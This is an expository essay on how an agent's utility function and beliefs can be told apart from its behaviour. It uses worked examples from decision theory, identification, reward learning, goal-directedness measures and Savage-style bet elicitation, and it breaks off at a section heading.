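# Separating an agent's utility from its beliefs: what behaviour reveals about each and what each predicts

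## An agent as a utility function plus beliefs, and what it means to identify them

Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists often describe a decision-maker, or agent, by what it wants and what it believes about the world. The agent can be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. A utility function represents what the agent wants by assigning a fixed number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes it wants more. The agent's beliefs are the probabilities it gives to the ways the world might be, whether or not those probabilities are accurate.

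Anyone who knows an agent's utility function and beliefs, and the rule for combining them, can work out what the agent will do. Inferring the utility function and beliefs from actions alone is harder, because different pairs can lead to the same action. A man who walks past a café may dislike coffee, or he may think the café is closed. The difference matters as soon as something changes. If he learns that the café is open, he will turn round in the second case but not in the first.

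### The parts of the model

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, starts from outcomes and states. An outcome is something that may happen to the agent and that it cares about. A state is a feature of the world that the agent does not control and may be unsure of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a walk on a day when it may rain, where the states are rain and no rain. A walk without an umbrella is very comfortable if the day stays dry and miserable if it rains. A walk with an umbrella is merely comfortable in either case. The agent assigns utilities to these three kinds of walk and has beliefs about the weather. The statistician Leonard Savage built his 1954 theory of choice on this distinction.

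The standard way to combine the two is expected utility. Multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of the state that produces it, and add up:

expected utility of an act = sum over states *s* of P(*s*) × *u*(outcome of the act in *s*)

The walker assigns a utility of 10 to the very comfortable walk, 7 to the comfortable one and 0 to the miserable one, and puts the chance of rain at 0.2. Going without the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is higher than the 7 from taking it, so the walker leaves it at home.

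Then the sky darkens. Bayes' rule tells the walker how far to revise the probability of rain:

P(rain given clouds) = P(clouds given rain) × P(rain) / P(clouds)

Suppose the walker expects dark clouds before 90% of wet walks and 20% of dry ones. Seeing them raises the walker's probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.18/0.34, or about 0.53. Going without the umbrella now has an expected utility of about 4.7, so the walker now fetches it, even though the utilities of the outcomes are unchanged.

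A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives the agent's action in each situation, such as "no umbrella under a clear sky, umbrella under dark clouds". Behaviour alone can reveal only the policy. The procedure that turns utility and beliefs into a policy is the decision rule. Here that rule is to maximise expected utility, but there are others. A walker who always picks the act with the least bad worst case carries an umbrella every day, and so behaves just like a maximiser who expects rain.

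Most agents worth predicting choose repeatedly, and each choice affects the next. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) treats as the framework shared by econometrics and machine learning. The owner of an ageing car can illustrate the model's parts.

| Part | What it is | The car owner |
|---|---|---|
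| State, *s* | The current situation | The car has done 150,000 km |
| Action, *a* | What the agent can do | Keep the car or replace it |
| Transition, *p* | The probability of each next state, given the current state and the action | If kept, the car has a one in ten chance of breaking down this year |
| Reward, *r* | The utility of this one step | The use of a car, less the year's bills |
| Discount factor, β | The weight of the next step's reward against this one's | With β = 0.9, a reward of 100 next year counts as 90 now |

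The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Bellman's equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, reduces this to one step at a time:

V(*s*) = the largest value, over actions *a*, of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + β × expected V(next state) ]

The value of a situation is the reward now plus the discounted value of the situation that follows, assuming the agent takes the best available action. The reward function is utility in sequential form. The transition probabilities, as the agent conceives them, are its world model, meaning its beliefs about what follows from each action. "State" has a slightly different meaning here than in Savage's framework, where the walker does not know the state. The car owner can read the state from the odometer and is unsure only about what comes next.

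### Why utility stays fixed while beliefs move

Logic doesn't require an agent's utility function to stay fixed, and the best-known case for assuming that it does is methodological. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that an economist who explains a change in behaviour by a change in taste has nothing left to investigate, while one who assumes stable tastes has to keep looking for changes in prices or incomes. They applied this assumption to cases where tastes seem to change. For example, people who listen to a lot of good music come to listen to more of it, seemingly because their taste for it grows. Stigler and Becker proposed that practice makes listeners better at appreciating music, so that an hour of listening yields more of what they wanted all along. They granted that the assumption of stable tastes can't be proved directly and that its results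 must justify it. They also held that tastes differ little from one person to the next, but this is a much bolder claim, and the two-part model doesn't depend on it. The model requires only that one agent's utility stay the same from the observation to the prediction.

Another, simpler reason to hold utility fixed is that if it could change at any step, every sequence of actions would fit some sequence of utilities, and an observer could infer nothing about the next action. Beliefs can change without causing this problem, because an observer who knows the agent's starting beliefs and what it saw can use Bayes' rule to calculate the new ones.

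Some apparent changes of desire are consistent with a fixed utility function. The walker "wants" an umbrella once the clouds arrive, but only as a means to a dry walk, so in the model this want belongs to the policy. Ulysses is a harder case. He has his crew tie him to the mast because he foresees that the sirens' song will make him want to stay on their island. Adding "after hearing the sirens" to the description of the outcomes would keep his utility function fixed, but this kind of redescription can reconcile the theory with any behaviour, a worry that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses at length. The assumption of fixed utility can therefore be tested only if the observer settles the list of outcomes before looking at the behaviour.

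### Two doors and four agents

A corridor has a door at its north end and another at its south, with tea behind one and coffee behind the other. An agent in the middle wants either tea or coffee, and it assigns probability 0.9 or 0.1 to the tea being behind the north door. The drink it wants has utility 1 and the other has utility 0, so its probability for the tea's location determines the expected utility of choosing each door.

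| The agent wants | Its probability that tea is north | Expected utility of north | Expected utility of south | First move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | North |
| Tea | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | South |
| Coffee | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | South |
| Coffee | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | North |

The tea-lover, who assigns probability 0.9 to the tea being to the north, and the coffee-lover, who assigns it 0.1, both go north. Their different beliefs and preferences lead to the same choice, at least until one of them opens the door and finds the wrong drink.

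A line of algebra shows how general this is. Write *q* for the agent's probability that the tea is north, and *d* for the utility of tea minus the utility of coffee. Then

expected utility of north − expected utility of south = (2*q* − 1) × *d*

The first factor is belief and the second is utility, and the move depends only on the sign of their product. Reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged. Belief and utility would still not be identifiable separately if the agent sometimes took the worse door, less often the more it had to lose. The frequency of these mistakes would show the size of the product, but *d* = 1 with *q* = 0.9, *d* = 2 with *q* = 0.7, and *d* = −1 with *q* = 0.1 all give 0.8.

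### Identified, partly identified, observationally equivalent

Econometricians call a complete specification of the unknowns a "structure", which in the corridor means one utility–belief pair. In *identification*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, Dufour and Hsiao (2008) call two structures observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of the data. With first moves as the data, the tea-lover at 0.9 and the coffee-lover at 0.1 are observationally equivalent. An unknown is identified if only one value of it could have produced the distribution of the data, which is also the definition in *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023). By that definition, a northward move identifies neither the agent's utility nor its belief. It partly identifies the pair, because it narrows the four possible agents to two.

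Watching the same choice a thousand times would still leave those two explanations, so this is a failure of identification rather than a shortage of data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make the same point about sequential problems in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In these problems, several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data.

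Partial identification can still support some predictions. Dufour and Hsiao extend the definition to any function of the unknowns. The data identify such a function if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent structures. After a move north, both remaining agents believe that the drink they want is probably behind the north door. The observer can therefore predict that the agent will go north again tomorrow if it learns nothing overnight, but not what it would order in a café.

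How much the observer can infer depends on the list of candidates, and a short list can make weak evidence look decisive. If the observer learns separately that the agent wants tea, the northward move identifies its belief as 0.9, but only because the example allows just two beliefs. If the probability could be any number from 0 to 1, the same move by the same agent would show only that *q* is at least one half.

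Some differences between utility functions have no meaning, so they are not worth identifying. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, someone ranks three holidays, with Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have utility 4. The second scale is the first multiplied by 4 with 1 added, and the two agree on every choice. The same holds for any positive multiplier and any added constant, because every act's expected utility changes by the same multiplier and constant, which keeps the acts in the same order. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly have different zeros and units but measure the same temperatures.

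Utility has no natural zero or unit, so a utility of 4 means nothing by itself. Comparisons of gaps are meaningful, as when Bangkok's utility lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The corridor has only two outcomes, so there is just one gap and nothing to compare it with, and "wants tea" fully describes the utility function. The choice of scale is arbitrary only if the same scale applies in every state of the world. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) shows that rescaling utility separately in each state lets a different belief fit the same choices, so those choices don't settle what the agent believes.

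### Goal, world model and policy

The corridor example involves what the agent wants, what it expects each door to lead to, and which way it goes. Given any two of these, one can try to work out the third. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to relate its work to two older fields.

| Given | Sought | Method | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
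| Goal and world model | Policy | Planning | It wants tea and thinks tea is north, so it will go north |
| World model and policy | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning | It thinks tea is north and goes north, so it wants tea |
| Policy and goal | World model | World-model extraction | It goes north and wants tea, so it thinks tea is north |

Planning is the easy direction in principle, since Bellman's equation has exactly one solution for V, though finding it can take a lot of computation. The two inverse problems, recovering the reward function and recovering the transition probabilities, require richer data. Richens and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a reward function only from the agent's optimal policy in several environments. Similarly, they find that determining the transition probabilities requires the agent's policy for several goals. They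 prove that the policies of agents competent at enough multi-step goals contain an accurate model of the real environment. Recovering beliefs that may be false requires a different assumption, that the agent does nearly as well as it can according to its own model.

An observer who knows only the policy has one quantity out of three. Rawat and Rust count parameters to show how far short this falls. By their formula, a problem with ten states and two actions has 211 unknowns in its rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor, but the policy has only ten free numbers, so identifying the unknowns requires further assumptions.

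Even if only one combination of utility function and beliefs fitted an agent's behaviour, it would be a description of that behaviour, and the agent need not contain anything that corresponds to either part. Richens and colleagues observe that it may be possible to fit a utility function and a world model to a policy that picks actions at random. Prediction depends on whether the fitted pair still matches the agent's behaviour when conditions change.

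### The order of work

Whether an agent's utility must be separated from its beliefs depends on what we want to predict. A record of past moves is enough to predict the next move in the same corridor, but it may not be enough when conditions change. For example, Denmark has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and they have varied so little that past behaviour could not directly show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what the same consumers would do under other taxes.

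Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that agents' beliefs match the true probabilities. In the corridor, an observer could check behind the doors for a few weeks, find the tea north nine days in ten, and assume the agent gives a probability of 0.9 to the tea being north. If the agent then goes north, the observer concludes that it prefers tea. But the observer would conclude the same about an agent that prefers coffee and is wrong about which door the coffee is behind.

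With the assumptions in place, the observer collects behaviour that can tell the remaining candidates apart. More first moves through the same two doors don't help. A single choice between tea and coffee, both in plain view, shows which the agent prefers, because the choice no longer depends on its beliefs about where the drinks are.

The fourth step is to check the model on behaviour that was not used to fit it. A good fit to the original data cannot serve as this check, because every observationally equivalent candidate fits those data equally well. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case. Under the standard model of noisy choice, setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, whatever the true rewards are.

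The last step is prediction, which should use every remaining candidate for the agent's utility and beliefs. If the candidates all imply the same action, we can forecast that action even though the agent's utility and beliefs are still partly unknown. Otherwise, the forecast has to list every action they imply.

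## Which predictions depend on utility and which on beliefs

Predicting where the agent in the corridor will end up takes less information than predicting which way it will go first. Suppose the tea is in fact behind the north door, and the agent can walk back and try the other door if it finds the wrong drink.

| The agent wants | Its probability that tea is north | First move | What it finds | Where it ends up |
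|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.9 | North | Tea | At the tea |
| Tea | 0.1 | South | Coffee | At the tea |
| Coffee | 0.9 | South | Coffee | At the coffee |
| Coffee | 0.1 | North | Tea | At the coffee |

Opening either door shows the agent where both drinks are, so after one look all four agents have the same belief. They then differ only in utility, so both tea-lovers finish at the tea and both coffee-lovers at the coffee. But the first move depends on both utility and belief. No two agents share both a first move and a final state, so an observer who sees both can identify the agent's utility and initial belief. In the earlier notation, the first move gives the sign of (2*q* − 1) × *d* and the final state gives the sign of *d*, so together they determine the sign of 2*q* − 1. That sign determines *q* here because the example allows only two beliefs.

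The final state reveals the agent's utility only if going back for the better drink would add more utility than the walk takes away. Suppose the walk between the doors lowers the agent's utility by 1.2, while the better drink would raise it by only 1. The tea-lover that went south then stays there and drinks the coffee, and an observer who judges by its final location will mistake it for a coffee-lover.

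### What each part predicts

A utility function predicts an agent's end state from many starting points if the agent has the skill and means to act, and its beliefs about what matters become accurate while it can still act on them. Its initial beliefs then affect only how it gets there. Predicting anything earlier usually requires knowing its beliefs too.

| What we want to predict | What the prediction needs |
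|---|---|
| Where the agent ends up once it knows the facts | Utility |
| Its first move and its route | Utility and beliefs |
| Its mistakes, such as trying the wrong door first | Utility, beliefs and the facts |
| How far a piece of news changes its probabilities | Beliefs |
| Whether the news changes what it does | Utility and beliefs |
| What it would give up to find out more | Utility and beliefs |

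Agents that behave alike can respond differently to the same news if their beliefs differ. Suppose two tea-lovers are about to go north, one with probability *q* = 0.9 that the tea is there and the other with *q* = 0.6. A porter who is right four times in five tells them that the tea is south. By Bayes' rule, the first agent's probability that the tea is north falls to 0.69, so it still goes north. The second agent's falls to 0.27, so it goes south.

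We can use the same numbers to calculate what each agent would pay for the porter's advice. The less certain tea-lover has a 60% chance of finding tea if it goes to the north door without asking and an 80% chance if it follows the advice, so the advice is worth 0.2 in utility. The advice is worth nothing to the more certain tea-lover, which will go north whatever the porter says. Coffee-lovers with the same probabilities would pay the same amounts. So if an agent pays for information, we can infer that it is unsure about something it cares about, but not which drink it wants.

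This calculation assumes that the agent values information only as a means to better choices. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) contrasts this standard model with active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent also values information for its own sake. An agent of that kind, with *q* = 0.9, would give up something to hear the porter, because the answer would change its beliefs even though it couldn't change its choice. An observer who assumed the standard decision rule would underestimate how sure this agent was about the tea.

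### Why beliefs tend to become accurate

Predicting an end state from utility alone relies on the agent's beliefs improving, and a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 gives conditions under which they do. Two agents start with different probabilities, P and Q, for an endless stream of observations, and both watch the same stream. The theorem requires that P not rule out anything that Q considers possible. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, explains, the following distance then shrinks to zero, with probability 1 according to Q:

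distance = the largest gap, over all future events *A*, between P(*A* given the data) and Q(*A* given the data)

The theorem is about agreement, but it also covers accuracy if Q is the process that actually generates the data. An agent that rules out nothing that can happen will eventually forecast about as well as someone who knew the process from the start.

The proof tracks the ratio of the probabilities that Q and P assigned to the data so far. As long as the two forecasts differ, new data tend to be more probable under one than the other, which changes the ratio. Under the theorem's condition the ratio converges to a finite positive number, so the forecasts cannot keep differing.

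QuantEcon illustrates the process with a sceptic and an optimist who watch the same coin. The sceptic starts with a probability of heads of 1/9 and the optimist with 8/9. After *n* flips with *k* heads, their probabilities for the next flip are

sceptic: (1 + *k*) / (9 + *n*)

optimist: (8 + *k*) / (9 + *n*)

The difference is 7/(9 + *n*), which falls from 0.78 at the start to 0.06 after 100 flips and 0.01 after 600. The distance in the theorem falls much more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23 after 600 flips in QuantEcon's simulation, because it also includes events in the far future, such as the share of heads over thousands of flips. The number of flips has to grow about fourfold to halve this distance.

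QuantEcon points out that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the simulated coin, which lands heads with probability exactly 0.65. Both agents spread their beliefs smoothly over all possible values, so each gives probability zero to any exact value. Their forecasts of the next flip still approach 0.65. This weaker kind of accuracy is often enough to predict choices, since the tea-lover only has to learn which door is the better bet.

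### When beliefs stay wrong

Parmigiani (2012) sums up the theorem in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* by saying that all rational and "not too opinionated" agents will agree, given enough common data. Agents that are too opinionated may never agree. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero. If one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that it does so 70% of the time, no number of flips will change either one's mind. The distance between their beliefs remains 1, the maximum.

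An open-minded agent can also remain wrong, because its choices determine what it sees. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price. He modelled this as a two-armed bandit, the standard problem of a gambler choosing between two slot machines with unknown odds. Each price the seller tries brings in money and information about demand. Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn which price is better.

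For example, a shopkeeper earns £1 from every customer at the old price and would earn £4 per sale at a new, higher price. Half the customers will pay the new price if the town is rich, for an average profit of £2 per customer, and none will if it is poor. The shopkeeper thinks the two equally likely and discounts profit by a factor of β = 0.9 per customer. One sale at the new price would prove that the town is rich. Charging the old price for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = £10, and charging the new price for ever in a rich town is worth £20.

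Let *g* be the shopkeeper's probability that the town is rich. Trying the new price on one more customer, then going back to the old price if that customer refuses, is worth

(*g*/2) × (4 + 0.9 × 20) + (1 − *g*/2) × 0.9 × 10 = 9 + 6.5*g*

This is more than £10 only if *g* is above about 0.15. Each refusal lowers *g*, from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9, so after three refusals in a row the shopkeeper returns to the old price. Sales at the old price give no information about the new one, so *g* stays at 1/9 from then on.

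In a rich town, three refusals in a row happen one time in eight, so one in eight shopkeepers who reason perfectly will give up and earn half of what they could for the rest of their lives. A more patient shopkeeper, with β = 0.99, gives up only after six refusals, which lowers the chance of this mistake to one in 64. The problem can be worse when customers have their own reasons to refuse. In the model of *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, the seller often does best to post prices that reveal nothing useful.

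An observer who knows that the town is rich, and assumes that the shopkeeper knows it too, will conclude that the shopkeeper doesn't care much about money. Watching for more years won't correct this mistake, because the shopkeeper will keep charging the same price. Telling the shopkeeper that the town is rich would correct it, because a shopkeeper who wants money will then raise the price.

### Foreseeing a win without foreseeing the moves

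Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the case for predicting from goals in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, using the example of a weak chess player trying to predict a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". The weak player can't foresee either man's moves. In any position, the weak player's best guess is the move that looks strongest to a weak player, whichever man is to move. But the weak player can still predict that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov, and a draw or a loss would refute that prediction.

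The prediction that Kasparov will beat Mr. G can't come from utility alone, because both players want to win. The rule "players end up where they want to be" would also predict a win for Mr. G. To predict that Kasparov will win, we must also judge that he is better at steering the game. Both players know the rules and see the whole board, so there is little room for false beliefs about the present situation. Their beliefs can be wrong only about what will follow from a move, and Kasparov's are wrong less often.

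Yudkowsky is more explicit about beliefs in his second example, in which a friend is driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, and he would predict this from any starting point in the city. He says he has to assume that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows enough about the city. He doesn't need to know the streets himself, or which of them the friend knows.

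The last assumption covers the destination as well as the streets. If the city has two airports and the friend has the wrong one in mind, the friend will drive skilfully to the wrong one. The friend's utility is the same as before, but nothing along the way corrects the mistake, so the false belief determines where they end up.

### Where Maxi will look

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published an experiment that isolates the contribution of belief. They told children about a boy, Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a blue cupboard. While he is out playing, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. The children had to say where Maxi would look when he came back wanting his chocolate. The youngest, aged three, pointed to the green cupboard, where the chocolate was, but most of those over six pointed to the blue one, where Maxi thought it was.

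The test depends on Maxi's belief being false. If the chocolate had stayed where he left it, a child who reasoned from Maxi's belief would have given the same answer as a child who reasoned from the facts. Any test of whether an observer has recovered an agent's beliefs likewise needs the agent to have a false belief, because when the beliefs are accurate, the observer can do equally well by ignoring them and using the facts.

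Maxi's false belief predicts only his first move. He will find the blue cupboard empty, and if he keeps looking he will end up at the green one, as he would have if he had known all along. An agent does not always get a second try, however. Levine imagines a pizza delivery drone whose map marks a motorway as the customer's address. Its goal is harmless, but it will set the pizza down in traffic. Someone who wants to know whether the drone is safe must therefore check its map as well as its goal.

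### Does the model predict anything?

A serious objection to all of this is that some utility function fits any behaviour whatsoever. The construction is short. For every possible history and every action, set

*u*(history, action) = 1 if the agent's policy takes that action after that history, and 0 otherwise

Whatever the agent does, it gets the highest possible utility at every step. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which also maximises a utility function of this kind. The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point to argue that an agent need not pursue goals just because it can be described as maximising expected utility. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument as two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour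 is directed at a goal. It accepts the argument as sound but holds that the argument misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goals.

The objection is correct about prediction, within limits. Suppose an agent has gone north on ten mornings. One utility function gives 1 for going north every morning, and another gives 1 for going north ten times and south ever after. Both fit the record, but they predict different directions for the eleventh morning. If every function that fits is a candidate and none is likelier than another, the observer has learned nothing about which way the agent will go that morning.

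Fixing the list of outcomes in advance removes most of these candidate utility functions. If the only outcomes are tea and coffee, no utility function over them can distinguish the tenth morning from the eleventh. A more flexible approach keeps all the candidates but gives more weight to those with short descriptions, such as "wants tea". A function that has to list the right action for every history is as long as the policy it copies, so replacing the policy with it doesn't shorten the description of the agent.

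Applying the same preference for simplicity directly to policies, without utility, leads to different predictions. Suppose the tea was behind the north door on all ten mornings. The simplest policy that fits is "go north", and the simplest utility function is "wants tea". On the eleventh morning the doors are glass, and the agent can see the tea to the south. The simple policy predicts that the agent will go north, while the simple utility function, combined with an accurate belief, predicts that it will go south.

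### Simple utilities against simple policies

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this contrast into a statistical test. The test compares two kinds of explanation for the path of a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" reacts only to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move. With 24 such situations and four possible moves, there are about 10^14 deterministic devices. An "agent" wants to reach one of the four balloons, knows the layout and usually takes a shortest path. The test gives each kind a prior probability of one half and updates on the triangle's moves with Bayes' rule.

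| The triangle's path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

These odds measure how well the explanations predict, because the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities that the explanation assigned to each move just before it happened. The results partly support the simplicity reply. Assuming a simple utility function predicts some paths far better than assuming a simple reaction, and others far worse, so the assumption can turn out to be wrong.

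The result also depends on which candidate explanations the observer considers. On one path the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. The agent explanation with a fixed goal predicted this path much worse than the device explanation did. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change occasionally, the agent explanation predicted it much better than the device explanation. An observer who considered only fixed goals would therefore have mistaken an agent whose goal changed for a device.

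Orseau and colleagues note that "if the room is too cold, turn on the heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of a thermostat. To distinguish them, Levine suggests connecting the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat will then cool it further. The first description predicts this, but the second, combined with accurate beliefs about the wiring, does not. Orseau and colleagues also point out that one of the neural networks in the game-playing program AlphaGo plays Go well by reacting to each position without any search. A mechanical description of that network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A utility function can therefore be the best summary of a system that does no planning.

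"Simple policy" also has no single meaning. If a policy can be any computer program, then "work out the shortest path to the tea and take it" is itself a policy. Its description is the goal plus a planning procedure that is the same for every goal. Orseau and colleagues observe that describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, however long the observer watches. With enough data, a preference for short programs would lead to the same predictions as a preference for simple utilities. The two preferences differ sharply only when policies have to be direct reactions, as in the grid, or when slow programs also count as complex. In the second case, Orseau and colleagues run into the opposite problem. The computation needed for planning isn't counted against the agent explanation, so almost anything may look like an agent unless complex utility functions carry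 an extra penalty.

Other measures of how goal-directed a policy is raise similar problems. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares two ways of producing a policy. The first draws a reward function at random and finds a near-optimal policy for it, and the second draws a policy at random. A policy counts as more goal-directed the more likely it is under the first method relative to the second. Suppose an agent can step left or right from each of ten squares in a row, and the reward is equally likely to be at either end. The first method produces "always step right" half the time, and the second produces it once in 1,024 times, so the ratio is 512. But "always step right" is also about as simple as a policy can be, so the high score rules out a random policy but doesn't show that the agent has a goal rather than a habit.

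*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes an agent whose behaviour was stronger evidence for a different utility function than for the one it was maximising. In a grid where the reward covered four squares, the best policy always headed for the nearest part of that region. The policy did just as well on a utility function that rewarded only the nearer squares, and because fewer policies do well on that function, success on it counts as stronger evidence of a goal. The policy's goal-directedness score was 18.9 for the true reward and about 35 when the utility function was not fixed in advance. Both functions predict the same path, but their predictions differ if something blocks the nearer squares. When the decision rule is also unknown, preferring simpler explanations provably fails to identify the true utility function.

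The strongest evidence for simple policies comes from *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Its method, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that might explain what an agent has done so far, weighs them by how well they fit, and uses the best ones to predict the next action. Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with three alternatives, including AutoToM, which infers the agent's goals and beliefs. They tested the methods on simulated agents in a grid world and a simulated household, and on people playing in the grid world. ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives, and it predicted people's actions about as well as other people did.

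The grid world favoured ROTE somewhat, since Jha and colleagues had written its ten simulated agents as small programs. This advantage can't explain the results for people or for the household robot, which a language model controlled. But the programs could also contain goals. Some of the simulated agents searched for the shortest route to a target, and in one household example the winning program amounted to "bring the toys to the chairs". ROTE leaves out a separate account of beliefs and a fresh calculation of the best action at every step.

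Jha and colleagues illustrate a script with a person stepping onto a pedestrian crossing, whose next few steps we can predict without knowing where they are going. If roadworks close the crossing, the script no longer applies. To predict which way the person will turn, we need to know where they want to go and which other crossings they know about.

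## Measuring utility and belief from choices among bets

An observer can offer an agent bets instead of waiting for it to do something revealing. A bet pays one prize if a proposition is true and another if it is false, and the observer can vary both the prizes and the proposition. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described how to use such bets to measure utility and belief together, and later theorists proved theorems based on his idea. These theorems assume that a prize is worth the same to the agent whatever else happens. Without that assumption, two people can make the same choices among all bets even though they assign different probabilities to the propositions.

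### Ramsey's procedure

The value of a bet depends on both utility and belief, so an observer seems to need one to measure the other. Ramsey avoided this problem by starting with a proposition that the agent considers exactly as likely to be true as false, which an observer can find without knowing any utilities.

Offer the agent a bet that pays £100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and then the same bet with the prizes swapped. Suppose the agent prefers £100 to nothing but is indifferent between the two bets. Write *h* for its probability of heads. As in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, we can set the two expected utilities equal:

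*h* × *u*(£100) + (1 − *h*) × *u*(£0) = *h* × *u*(£0) + (1 − *h*) × *u*(£100)

This rearranges to (2*h* − 1) × [*u*(£100) − *u*(£0)] = 0, the same kind of product that determined the first move in the corridor. The two utilities differ, so *h* must be 1/2. The algebra works only if the agent doesn't care how the coin lands, apart from the prizes. Ramsey called a proposition that meets this condition, such as "the coin lands heads", ethically neutral.

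The observer can now use the coin to measure utilities. The observer assigns £0 a utility of 0 and £100 a utility of 1, then looks for the sum that the agent likes exactly as much as a coin bet between £100 and nothing. If that sum is £40, its utility is 1/2. If the agent likes £15 as much as a coin bet between £40 and nothing, £15 has utility 1/4. The observer can keep halving the gaps in utility until the scale is fine enough.

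Once the observer knows the agent's utilities, they can measure any of its other beliefs. Suppose the agent is indifferent between £15 for certain and a bet that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. The bet's expected utility is P(rain) × 1, and £15 has utility 1/4, so the agent's probability of rain is 1/4. An observer who divided £15 by £100 instead of using the utilities would have estimated 0.15.

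If the prize is money, this last step requires the rain to be neutral too, meaning that £100 must be worth as much to the agent on a wet day as on a dry one.

### What Savage, Anscombe and Aumann proved

Savage's 1954 theory does not need a special coin. The observer considers the agent's preferences among all acts, where an act assigns a prize to every state. Savage listed conditions, or axioms, that these preferences should satisfy. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, sets out the three that do most to determine probabilities.

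| Axiom | What it requires, for bets on the weather |
|---|---|
| P2 | If two bets pay the same as each other when it is dry, changing that shared payment doesn't change which bet the agent prefers |
| P3 | An agent that prefers £10 to £5 also prefers them in that order when the prize arrives only if it rains, unless it thinks rain impossible |
| P4 | An agent that would rather win £100 on rain than on a home victory for the local team would also rather win £10 that way |

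Under P4, the size of the prize doesn't affect which event the agent prefers to bet on, so the observer can conclude that the agent thinks rain is more likely than a home victory. From these axioms and some more technical ones, Savage proved that the agent chooses as if it maximised expected utility, with the same utility function in every state. Only one probability distribution fits the agent's choices, and the utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

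In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the method by adding a roulette wheel with known chances. The observer looks for the chance *p* at which the agent is indifferent between "£100 if it rains" and a roulette ticket that wins £100 with chance *p* whatever the weather. Both bets have the same two prizes, so the utility scale doesn't affect the comparison, and *p* is the agent's probability of rain. The drawback is that the theory takes some probabilities for granted in order to measure others.

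Anscombe and Aumann assume that preferences are complete, consistent and continuous, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't reverse their order. These basic axioms imply only that the agent's preferences can be represented by a sum over states, in which each state may have its own utility function. A further axiom requires the agent to rank lotteries the same way in every state. The theorist can then represent the preferences with the same utility function in every state, and this choice of representation yields a single belief.

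The extra axiom and Savage's P3 and P4 all concern rankings. They require the agent to rank prizes in the same order, and to take the same risks with them, whether or not it rains, but they don't require an extra pound to be worth the same *amount* in both cases. *Belief identification by proxy* therefore distinguishes state-independent preferences, which an observer can check, from state-independent utility, which an observer who sees only bets has to assume. The probabilities are unique only under that assumption. Karni (2011), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, concludes that Savage's probabilities do not give Bayesian statistics the behavioural foundation that many people thought they did.

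Choices sometimes reveal that an agent's utility for money depends on the state of the world. If someone is cautious with money on dry days and reckless on wet ones, no single utility function fits both, and their choices violate the axioms. The dependence is harder to detect when an agent satisfies every axiom.

### Two people who place the same bets

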